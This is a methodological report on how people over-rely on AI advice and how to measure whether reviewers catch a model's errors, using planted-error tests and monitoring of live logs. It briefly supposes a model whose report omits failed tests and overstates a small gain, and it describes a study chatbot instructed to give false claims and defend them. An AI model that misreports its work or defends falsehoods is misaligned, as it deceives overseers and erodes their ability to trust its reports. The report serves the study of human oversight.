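People who have seen an adviser be right many times have good reason to trust it more, but they may keep trusting it when the evidence in front of them contradicts its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

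| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists clearly did much worse when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right, but the experiment can't show how much the opening run of ten right suggestions contributed. Every radiologist saw that run, so there is no comparison group that didn't. The figures also don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

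People who see an adviser's mistakes can learn to be more selective. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. In one part of the game, an AI could answer without asking the humans. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. The right answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the AI.

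In the other part of the game, the players agreed on an initial answer, saw the two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. When the AIs disagreed, how often the players chose the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds, though the questions also changed. Overall, the players' initial answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Someone who always picked the better of the two AIs' answers would have scored 78 per cent, so these teams achieved complementarity.

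The players also rarely followed wrong advice. Gor and colleagues report that they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of 666 cases, and failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9 per cent of 998. These two groups add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the paper, so the rates are approximate. But in 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had agreed with the players. In the other 62, neither AI agreed, and the players gave up their right answer about eight times (13 per cent), which is still far below the rates in the chatbot experiments.

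About half of the failures to adopt a right answer came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players kept their own answer in 64.5 per cent of these cases, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. But their counts suggest that keeping their answer was reasonable. In at least 183 other cases, the players' answer was right, and one AI agreed with it while the other contradicted it. Players were therefore usually right to keep an answer that one of the AIs shared, and doing so was not underreliance unless they had some other clue about which AI was right.

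Wrong advice was easier to resist in the matches than it is in work with a strong model. The AIs were often wrong, the players knew it, and they soon learned the right answer to each question. A reviewer whose model is right 99 times in 100 gets little practice at resisting wrong advice.

### When errors are very rare

As errors become rarer, people catch a smaller share of them, and some of this decline is rational. Suppose a reviewer is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of 2, and wants to minimise total mistakes. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, the best strategy catches 84 per cent of the errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, it catches 46 per cent, and if one in a hundred is wrong, only 10 per cent. The reviewer is just as skilled and attentive in all three cases. When errors are that rare, most answers that look suspicious are right, so an override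 requires very strong evidence.

A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. But the rate may still be unacceptable if the errors are dangerous. In that case, the reviewer should override the model on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

Rarity also affects how people search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. The experiment involved no AI, but a reviewer looking for a model's occasional mistake is in a similar position. People who almost never find anything tend to stop searching sooner, before they reach the evidence that would have made the case look suspicious.

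The experiments on AI advice provide little evidence about how well people catch rare errors, because the advice was wrong so often. The error rate was about 50 per cent in Shaw and Nave's experiments, 30 per cent in the main part of the mammogram study and close to 100 per cent in the film questions. If a model made only one error in every hundred or thousand answers, people would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, unless those errors were unusually easy to see.

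### Fluent and confident wording

A hesitant or muddled answer gives readers a reason to look more closely, but language models can write just as smoothly when they are wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording makes clinicians accept more errors.

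The quiz matches offer indirect evidence. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the players chose. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question. Coherent reasoning and a clear understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. Explanations that cited specific clues were more likely both to be chosen and to come from an AI that was right.

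Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the explanations for understanding and coherence. It may have given higher scores to answers it already classed as correct, which would make these qualities look more useful than they are. The players might not have been able to judge these qualities as well as GPT-4o did.

Stated confidence did little to help the players choose between the AIs, because 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. The players seldom relied on it. In the roughly 11 cases where they used it to settle a disagreement, they were right about six times. On one question, they correctly chose an answer with 80 per cent confidence over one with 95 per cent, because the explanation for the 80 per cent answer cited the question more convincingly.

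Wording may also matter less than having an answer available. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically. Without money at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35 to 1 per cent, much as they had when people asked for the advice. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant language.

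### Reports that leave out or overstate what was done

When a model works on a task for hours, the person responsible for it often reads only its report. The report may be clear and consistent but still omit a failed test or describe a small gain as a large one. Reading the report carefully won't reveal this, because the evidence is in the underlying files and logs.

Suppose a company asks a model to find a faster way to run its stock forecasts. The model tries several methods and gets a small improvement from one of them. In its report, the model calls that method a success and leaves out the tests in which it did no better than the old one. A manager who sees only the report could easily approve a method that is barely an improvement.

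A manager who accepts the model's report without looking at the test results is overrelying on it if the results are one click away, but not if the manager has no access to them. Experiments like Shaw and Nave's, in which the advice is a short answer to a single question, don't show how often people would believe a misleading report on longer work.

### Whether expertise protects

Expertise helps people catch the model's errors, but less than many organisations assume. The best evidence that it helps comes from the mammogram study. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and they did no worse when it was right. They were therefore better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more likely to reject suggestions. Even so, they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

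In other studies, experts mainly relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI's estimate almost 0.2 less weight than those with under five years, other things being equal. This protects them from bad advice but also makes them reject some good advice. In the quiz matches, one of the strongest teams tended to reject right answers from the AIs, one of the weakest tended to accept wrong ones, and teams of middling skill balanced these two errors best. When the model is much better than the expert, the expert's general scepticism will usually do more harm than good.

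Expertise also has to be relevant to the case to help people catch errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors behaved much like members of the public, but the disease and the drug were invented, so the doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge to check the labels. Experts may also be unable to check a strong model's answer when it goes beyond current knowledge in their field.

Trials with chatbots show that doctors can rely on a model too much or too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors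 without it. The doctors who had the model therefore missed most of what it could have given them, although it's unclear from the scores whether they rejected its right answers or failed to ask for them.

Another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. It compared doctors whose model made errors with doctors whose model made none. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that, in what appears to be this trial, doctors with the error-free model scored 84.9 per cent and the others about 14 points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The result shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors. It doesn't show that they would have done better without the AI, or that the training was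 useless, since every doctor in the trial had both.

An evaluator should not treat a job title or training certificate as evidence that someone will catch a model's errors. The relevant skill is telling right answers from wrong ones on the kind of case the person reviews, and an evaluator can measure it only with cases of that kind.

### Recognising each condition

Several of these conditions often occur together, so a low catch rate alone doesn't show which one is responsible. The last column gives the sign that best distinguishes each condition from the others.

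| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill to verify | Strong that people accept errors they can't check; weaker on which skills help | With plenty of time and a warning that an answer may be wrong, the person still can't find the fault |
| Advice seen first | Strong that people move towards the advice; moderate that this causes serious errors | People move almost as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice |
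| Time pressure | Weak and mixed | The same people catch more errors of the same kind when they have longer |
| Long run of correct advice | Weak, because the mammogram study had no group without the run | People miss an error after a long run of right answers but catch a similar one after a recent mistake |
| Very rare errors | Strong in visual search; little evidence with AI advice | People catch the same planted errors less often when there are fewer of them |
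| Fluent or confident wording | Weak, mostly from correlations | People accept the same wrong answer more often when it sounds more confident |
| Reports that omit or overstate | Very little, because these experiments mostly tested short answers | People with access to the underlying work catch errors that those with only the report miss |

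## Running a controlled test with known errors

To measure how often people catch a model's errors, an evaluator needs cases where the model is wrong and someone knows the right answer. A strong model makes too few errors in ordinary work for this, so the evaluator plants errors among its right answers and counts how many the reviewers override. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the evaluator plants and how often they appear, so the evaluator needs to choose both carefully.

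### Setting up the arms

A full test compares four conditions, called arms, on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI as they would normally use it, and the person with the AI and a changed interface. The evaluator needs the last arm only to test a remedy, and should change one thing about the interface at a time.

Without the person-alone arm, nobody can tell whether people missed an error because of the advice or because the case was hard. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. An evaluator who had only the 39 per cent figure might have concluded that these cancers were very hard to see.

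The AI-alone arm needs no participants. Its score has to come from a random sample of ordinary cases with known outcomes, not from the planted errors, where the AI is wrong by design.

Researchers should assign reviewers to arms at random. Each reviewer can instead work in several arms, with different cases in each, which requires fewer people. Habits from one arm may then carry over to the next, so half of the reviewers should start with each version of the interface.

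The cases should vary in difficulty. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people did an easy and a difficult task with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or none. On the difficult task they were more accurate with the reliable aid than in the other two conditions. On the easy task the researchers found no difference between the three, so a test with only easy cases would have missed the reliable aid's benefit.

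### Whether to ask for an initial judgement

Most researchers ask people to answer before seeing the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made yes/no predictions about people from their profiles and rated their confidence, both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. An analyst can use the initial and final answers to calculate correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance.

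The drawback of asking for an initial judgement is that people who have already committed to an answer probably defer to the AI less than they would at work. *First Impressions* (2026) offers indirect evidence from AI summaries of user reviews. The summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, and often didn't change people's opinions at all when they saw them afterwards. If a workplace shows the advice together with the case, the test may understate overreliance there.

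The alternative is to randomly assign people to two groups, one that answers alone and one that sees the advice from the start. The evaluator then can't tell whose answers the advice changed, but can still set an upper limit on correct self-reliance. Suppose 60 per cent of the unaided group get the planted cases right, and 45 per cent of the advised group do. Because assignment was random, about 60 of every 100 people in the advised group would have been right alone. At most 45 of those 60 were still right after seeing the advice, so correct self-reliance is at most about 75 per cent.

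Guo and colleagues outline a third arrangement, in which participants judge 20 cases alone and then judge the same 20 with the AI. The advice can't influence the initial judgements, but people may remember their answers, and a second look can change an answer even without advice.

Separate groups are better where reviewers normally see the advice immediately. A small extra group that gives initial judgements would show how much asking for them changes the catch rate.

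### Choosing and checking the errors

The best planted errors are mistakes that the model made and someone later corrected. After a model upgrade, the evaluator should rerun those cases and keep only the ones the new model still gets wrong. If too few remain, the evaluator can alter some of the model's right answers, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning. The evaluator also has to change the explanation to match, because a contradiction would reveal the error.

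The evaluator can also write or select cases that the model is likely to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this less ideal because it may distort the mix of cases, and reviewers may learn to distrust any case that looks unusual. They suggest mixing past errors with altered answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly right, so when the answers are longer, the evaluator can insert one false claim into an otherwise correct answer.

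The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. People may not share this weakness, but a test without omissions couldn't show whether they do. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, so the scores can't be used to predict how many real errors the systems would catch. The study also didn't measure false alarms.

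The size of the planted errors also affects the result. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. The raters then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with scores at least two points away. Raters disagreed with 29 per cent of the planted scores that were two points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. They disagreed with 44 per cent overall, but the expected figure would be 35 per cent if 60 per cent of the AI's real errors were two points off, 30 per cent three and 10 per cent four. An evaluator should match the planted errors to the model's real ones in type and size, or weight the results to reflect the real mix.

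A panel of experts who won't take part in the test should check every planted error in advance. To check whether the planted errors resemble real ones, the evaluator gives each expert 40 real past errors and 40 planted ones, says that all 80 answers are wrong, and asks which are planted. An expert who can't tell them apart will usually get between 31 and 49 right.

A reviewer who accepts an error that nothing on the screen reveals is not overrelying on the AI, so the evaluator checks that reviewers could catch each error. The evaluator gives a panel of experts only what reviewers will see, with plenty of time and a warning that some answers are wrong. The evaluator also includes correct answers, so that an expert can't succeed by objecting to everything. An error stays in the test if, say, two of three experts find it and point to the same evidence.

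The report should still give the number of real errors that failed this check. If 25 in 100 failed, and reviewers catch half of the other 75, they will catch only about 38 per cent of the model's errors in use.

The checking must finish before the test starts. Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of their 34 planted scores because the experts did not clearly agree or spotting the error required outside knowledge. Raters appear to have seen all 34. Errors on which experts disagree are probably harder to catch, so removing them afterwards may have raised the catch rate.

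### Deciding how often errors appear

Planting errors more often than the model makes them saves reviewers' time, but it also makes people more alert. The clearest evidence comes from radiologists looking for cancers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study that inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

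Figures from Evans and colleagues suggest that signal detection theory can't fully correct for the rarity of cancers in the clinic. The correction assumes that rarity changes how readily people report a cancer but not how well they can see one. Radiologists wrongly reported cancer in 27 per cent of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20 per cent in the clinic. If their d′ had stayed at its laboratory value of 1.8, they would have missed about 17 per cent of the cancers in the clinic at that false alarm rate, but they missed 30 per cent. The estimate is rough, because the study had only 50 cancers and a clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways.

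A moderate frequency of errors doesn't solve the problem either. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that in an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 30 per cent of the tools when one image in a hundred contained one, and 16 per cent when one in ten did. A test at one in ten would therefore have understated the misses at one in a hundred by 14 percentage points.

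A test with many planted errors can overstate both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override its right answers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier research that people depend less on less reliable automation. Frequent errors can therefore also lead people to reject more right answers.

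*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how failures affect people's willingness to use an AI tool. The study showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, so five times as many failures lowered bids by less than a quarter. The experiment did not measure how many errors people would catch.

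In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. An evaluator should therefore give no feedback during the test unless reviewers get it at work.

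People may also notice an error by themselves and become warier. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI contradicted something participants were almost sure of and barely changed their minds. On the next case, they moved only about 0.7 percentage points less towards the AI's recommendation than they otherwise would have. One obvious error may therefore have little effect on the next case, though many errors could still change how people work.

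The safest choice is to plant errors as rarely as the model makes them. If that takes too long, the evaluator can plant errors at a different rate for each of two groups, such as 10 per cent and 2 per cent. If people catch a smaller share of the errors at 2 per cent than at 10 per cent, they will probably catch an even smaller share at 1 per cent.

A related design can show whether people's earlier experience with a system affects how they treat it later. In the first experiment of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, an aid was right on 90 per cent of the first 40 decisions for one group and 60 per cent for another. It was then right on 75 per cent for both groups, and nobody told them about the change. Any later difference between such groups must come from their earlier experience or from chance.

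### Participants, stakes and sessions

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. A test of a particular workplace needs the people who do the work there and the model they use. The experiments had 309 participants on average, which few workplaces can match, so each person tested will have to see more errors.

Pay, consequences and quotas should match the job as closely as possible. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, small rewards and penalties raised the share of right answers by about 5.5 percentage points among people with a chatbot, but hardly changed it among people without one. Paying participants for each right answer could therefore make a salaried workforce look more careful than it is. No payment can fully make up for reviewers knowing that no patient or customer depends on their answers.

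Instructions can change behaviour too. Dong and colleagues told their raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should "verify, don't copy", but didn't mention the planted scores. Such a warning belongs in a test only if reviewers also see it in their everyday work. To prove they had read the AI's advice, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* had to select the features it had highlighted. This prevents careless clicking, but it may make people study the advice more closely than they normally would.

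The test should run over several days, with sessions as long as a normal stretch of work, because a single short session can't show fatigue or growing habit. The evaluator should place the errors at random and record their positions so the analyst can see whether people catch fewer later on.

Participants must consent to a test in which the evaluator withholds some details, and the evaluator should explain those details afterwards. The debriefing should wait until everyone has finished, or early participants may warn the others. The evaluator first asks whether anything seemed odd and which errors looked planted, then reveals the planted errors and the right answers so that nobody leaves believing something false. Managers shouldn't see individual results, because reviewers who fear for their jobs may override any advice they doubt, and the test would then measure that fear.

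### How many errors and reviewers

The number of independent planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a catch rate of 50 per cent to within 10 points takes about 96 planted errors. Without planting, it would take about 9,600 ordinary cases for a model with a 1 per cent error rate to make that many errors, and somebody would have to establish the right answer to each case.

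Decisions by the same reviewer aren't independent, because careful people catch more errors than careless ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. It is 0 if two decisions by one reviewer are no more alike than decisions by two different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. The effective number of errors is

total / (1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × ICC)

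If twenty reviewers each see ten planted errors, the test yields 200 decisions. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to be correlated, so at an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the 200 decisions give about as much information as 105 independent ones (200 / 1.9).

| Reviewers | Errors each | Total decisions | Independent equivalent | Margin at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 | 12 points |
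| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 10 points |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 163 | 8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 | 8 points |

Doubling the number of reviewers helps almost as much as giving each reviewer eight times as many errors. With 20 reviewers and this ICC, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200 independent errors, however many errors each reviewer sees.

The formula also assumes that each reviewer sees different errors. Some errors are much easier to catch than others, so if everyone gets the same ten, the result depends on which ten the evaluator picked. If such differences account for 20 per cent of the variation, the 200 decisions give only as much precision as about 35 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 17 points. Spreading the same 200 decisions over 40 different errors reduces the margin to about 11 points.

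Comparing two interfaces takes more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the evaluator needs about 385 independent errors in each arm. If each reviewer sees ten errors and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.1, that means about 73 reviewers per arm. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent takes only about 90 independent errors per arm.

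The cases where the AI is right are just as important. By the break-even condition, reviewers who catch half the errors of a 99 per cent accurate model will lower overall accuracy if they override more than about 0.5 per cent of its right answers. Measuring a rate that small to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 3,000 right answers, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

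### Analysing the results

The analyst should decide before the test what counts as catching an error. Dong and colleagues counted a planted score as caught when a rater disagreed with it. The raters had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and the study reported that they seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent when the AI's score was planted and 17 per cent when it was right. Dong and colleagues concluded that people often recognise a bad score without acting on it, but a rater who spotted a bad AI score had no reason to change their own. In most workplaces, the final decision should determine whether an error was caught.

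A mixed-effects model is a regression that allows for differences between reviewers and between cases at the same time. To compare two interfaces, the analyst can fit

z(chance of an override) = a + b × wrong + g × new + h × wrong × new + reviewer + case

Here z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′, "wrong" is 1 when the AI is wrong and 0 when it is right, and "new" is 1 for the changed interface and 0 for the usual one. The coefficient b is the reviewers' d′ with the usual interface, and h is the change in d′ with the new one. If g is positive and h is near zero, the new interface has made reviewers more suspicious of all the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The last two terms give each reviewer and each case its own adjustment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* deals with the same dependence by calculating standard errors that allow for repeated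 participants and images.

The report should give the catch rate and the wrong-override rate together. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports both how often people missed errors and how often they doubted output that had none.

Testers then have to apply both rates to the model's natural error rate. Raters in the study by Dong and colleagues disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted scores and 10 per cent of the right ones. About 59 per cent of these objections were justified, because planted scores were so common in the test. If a model made ten errors in 1,000 answers, the same raters would object to about four of the errors and 99 of the right answers. Acting on every objection would make the answers much less accurate, which isn't obvious from the test rates alone.

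### A worked report

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI to approve prescriptions, and pharmacists check every approval. Records show that 1 per cent of the approved prescriptions were dangerous. The hospitals want to know whether the check works, and whether it would work better if the screen also showed the patient's kidney results, which pharmacists now have to open separately.

The evaluator randomly divides 60 pharmacists into three groups of 20. One group sees prescriptions without the AI's approval, one uses the current screen and one uses the new screen. Each pharmacist handles 200 prescriptions, ten of them dangerous, over four normal sessions. These ten come from a set of 100 past errors that the current model still makes, and a panel found the danger in all 100 from the patients' files. Two pharmacists in each group see each error. Nobody gives an initial judgement, because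 pharmacists don't do so at work.

The last column applies the results to 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous prescriptions blocked | Safe prescriptions blocked | Mistakes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | None | None | 100 |
| Pharmacists alone | 130 of 200 (65%) | 304 of 3,800 (8%) | 827 |
| AI and current screen | 84 of 200 (42%) | 38 of 3,800 (1%) | 157 |
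| AI and new screen | 116 of 200 (58%) | 76 of 3,800 (2%) | 240 |

Seeing the AI's approval lowered the catch rate by 23 points, so pharmacists accepted errors they would have caught alone. Correct self-reliance with the current screen was at most 65 per cent (42/65). The new screen raised the catch rate by 16 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 29) and wrong blocks by one point (0.1 to 1.9).

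Using the AI without any check would result in the fewest mistakes, but a dangerous prescription is worse than a delayed safe one. Per 10,000 prescriptions, the current check prevents 42 dangerous ones and delays 99 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous prescription is at least 2.4 times as bad as a delayed safe one. The new screen prevents another 16 dangerous prescriptions and delays another 99 safe ones, so it is better than the current check if a dangerous prescription is more than 6.2 times as bad. The hospitals judge it to be 50 times as bad and adopt the new screen.

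Errors were five times as common in this test as in real work, so the evaluator had ten more pharmacists use the current screen for 500 prescriptions each, of which 1 per cent were dangerous, as in real work. They blocked 16 of the 50 dangerous prescriptions, or 32 per cent, with an interval of 17 to 47 per cent. This estimate is too imprecise to show a real drop from 42 per cent, but the report should treat 42 per cent as the most the hospitals can expect.

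### Mistakes that would invalidate the test

A faulty answer key can make people look overreliant when they are not. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled medical images with AI help. When the researchers corrected the reference answers for 27 images, measured overreliance fell from 11.4 to 7.8 per cent. The number of AI errors that people accepted also depended on how one borderline grade was classified. It was 354, mostly false alarms, when the grade counted as healthy, and 533, all missed disease, when it counted as diseased. In the pharmacy test, if ten of the 100 "dangerous" prescriptions were really safe and every pharmacist rightly approved them, the true catch rate with the current screen would be 47 per cent instead of 42.

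Testing people on the same cases before and after a change makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of practice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases and then diagnosed them again on the same day with a language model's help. Some of any improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time. A control group that diagnosed the cases twice without the model would have shown how much.

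Treating every decision as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* counts its sample as 360 readings, from nine readers who each viewed 20 brain scans twice. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while very experienced readers' stayed at 19 of 30. Each set of 30 ratings seems to come from three readers and ten scans, so the difference between the groups could reflect the habits of one or two people. In the pharmacy test, the same mistake would narrow the interval around the 42 per cent catch rate from 32–52 to 35–49.

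Removing errors after seeing the results can raise the catch rate as much as a real improvement would. Suppose every pharmacist using the current screen missed the same 15 of the 100 errors, and the evaluator dropped those 15 as unfair. The catch rate would rise from 42 to 49 per cent.

The pharmacy result would also mean little if pharmacists could spot the planted errors without checking the AI's advice. Past cases might show old dates or the name of a doctor who has since left, and a pharmacist who noticed this could tell the others. The new screen would then seem to work best in whichever group heard about these clues first.

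## Monitoring live use when the right answer is unknown

After a controlled test ends, an organisation has only its logs of everyday work. These record the AI's advice and the person's decision, but usually not the right answer. The easiest figure to calculate from them is the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice.

Two reviewers can accept a model's answers at the same rate and still differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and each reviewer accepts 950 of its answers, or 95 per cent. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong answers and gets every question right. The other overrides 50 answers at random, which corrects two or three errors but changes about 47 right answers to wrong ones, leaving about 905 right.

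Changes in the acceptance rate are just as hard to interpret. If the next model is right 99 per cent of the time, a careful reviewer's rate should rise to about 99 per cent, but it would also rise if the reviewer stopped checking the advice.

The logs can still be used to set an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches, because a reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of answers they override. If a model errs in 1 per cent of cases and a reviewer overrides 0.4 per cent of its answers, the reviewer catches at most 40 per cent of the errors. Calculating this limit requires a recent estimate of the model's error rate, and the limit is uninformative when the reviewer overrides more answers than the model gets wrong.

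### Signs that someone checked

Logs often record how people reached a decision as well as what they decided. Time per case is most informative when it is too short for the person to have reviewed the case. A reviewer who approves a ten-page report after eight seconds has not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Even extra time spent on the case may not improve the decision, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters.

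A record of which sources people open is better evidence, if the evaluator knows which source would expose an error. If a drug's safety depends on kidney results on a separate page, a pharmacist who never opens that page can't have checked them. A pharmacist who opens the page may still misread the results.

For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the person's final text differs from the AI's, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. Large differences show that the person worked on the text, but someone can rewrite every sentence and keep a false claim. An evaluator should also expect few edits when the AI's text was good.

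Evaluators can also check which cases a reviewer overrides. Suppose a reviewer overrides the model on 20 of 1,000 cases, and 100 of the 1,000 are unusual or ones where the model was unsure. About two of the overrides would fall among those 100 by chance, so if 12 do, the reviewer is responding to something about the cases. But they may only be following the confidence score on the screen, which can make them look selective even if the score is useless, as it was on the deception transcripts that Xu and colleagues tested.

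All these signs lose value once managers turn them into targets, because a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

### Behaviour in conversations with a chatbot

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false claims about the trip. It also defended these errors when questioned. The researchers scored overreliance by how much of the false information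 ended up in participants' summaries and trip plans, and by how much worse participants did on the rankings with the chatbot than without it.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. They found five patterns:

- In trip planning, people with high scores pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
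- In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low scores began by reading through the task page.
- In the ranking task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low scores read its answer and then ranked the items themselves.
- In the summary task, people with high scores moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks. People with low scores made small edits at particular places.
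- In the ranking task, nine people with high scores paused, then typed and retyped questions to the chatbot.

The last pattern matters most for anyone designing a monitor. These people acted on their doubts, but they did so by questioning the chatbot that had made the error. One participant reported arguing with it until "it convinced me". A monitor that counted follow-up questions as checking would have classed these people as careful.

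Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately these patterns identify a person who is overrelying, and they write that they have too little data to build a predictive model. They kept 54 of 154 groups, partly by requiring that the average overreliance score in the test data be within 0.15 of the average in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since they used the test data to choose the groups, those data can't show how well the groups would predict new people's behaviour. Each stretch of activity was also given the person's score for the whole task, so the many overlapping stretches provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

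A larger problem for monitoring a strong model is that the chatbot gave false information in every task, so pasting its answers unedited was always a mistake. With a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, pasting answers unedited may be a sensible way to save effort. An organisation can therefore use these patterns to choose which cases to examine, but not to label a person as overreliant.

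### False threats in airport baggage

To find out whether people still catch errors, an organisation needs some live cases with known answers. Airports have created such cases for decades, because real bombs and guns are too rare for a screener's ordinary record to show much. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration under a 1990s contract, on a scanner that also detected explosives automatically. Besides measuring performance, airports use the method to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

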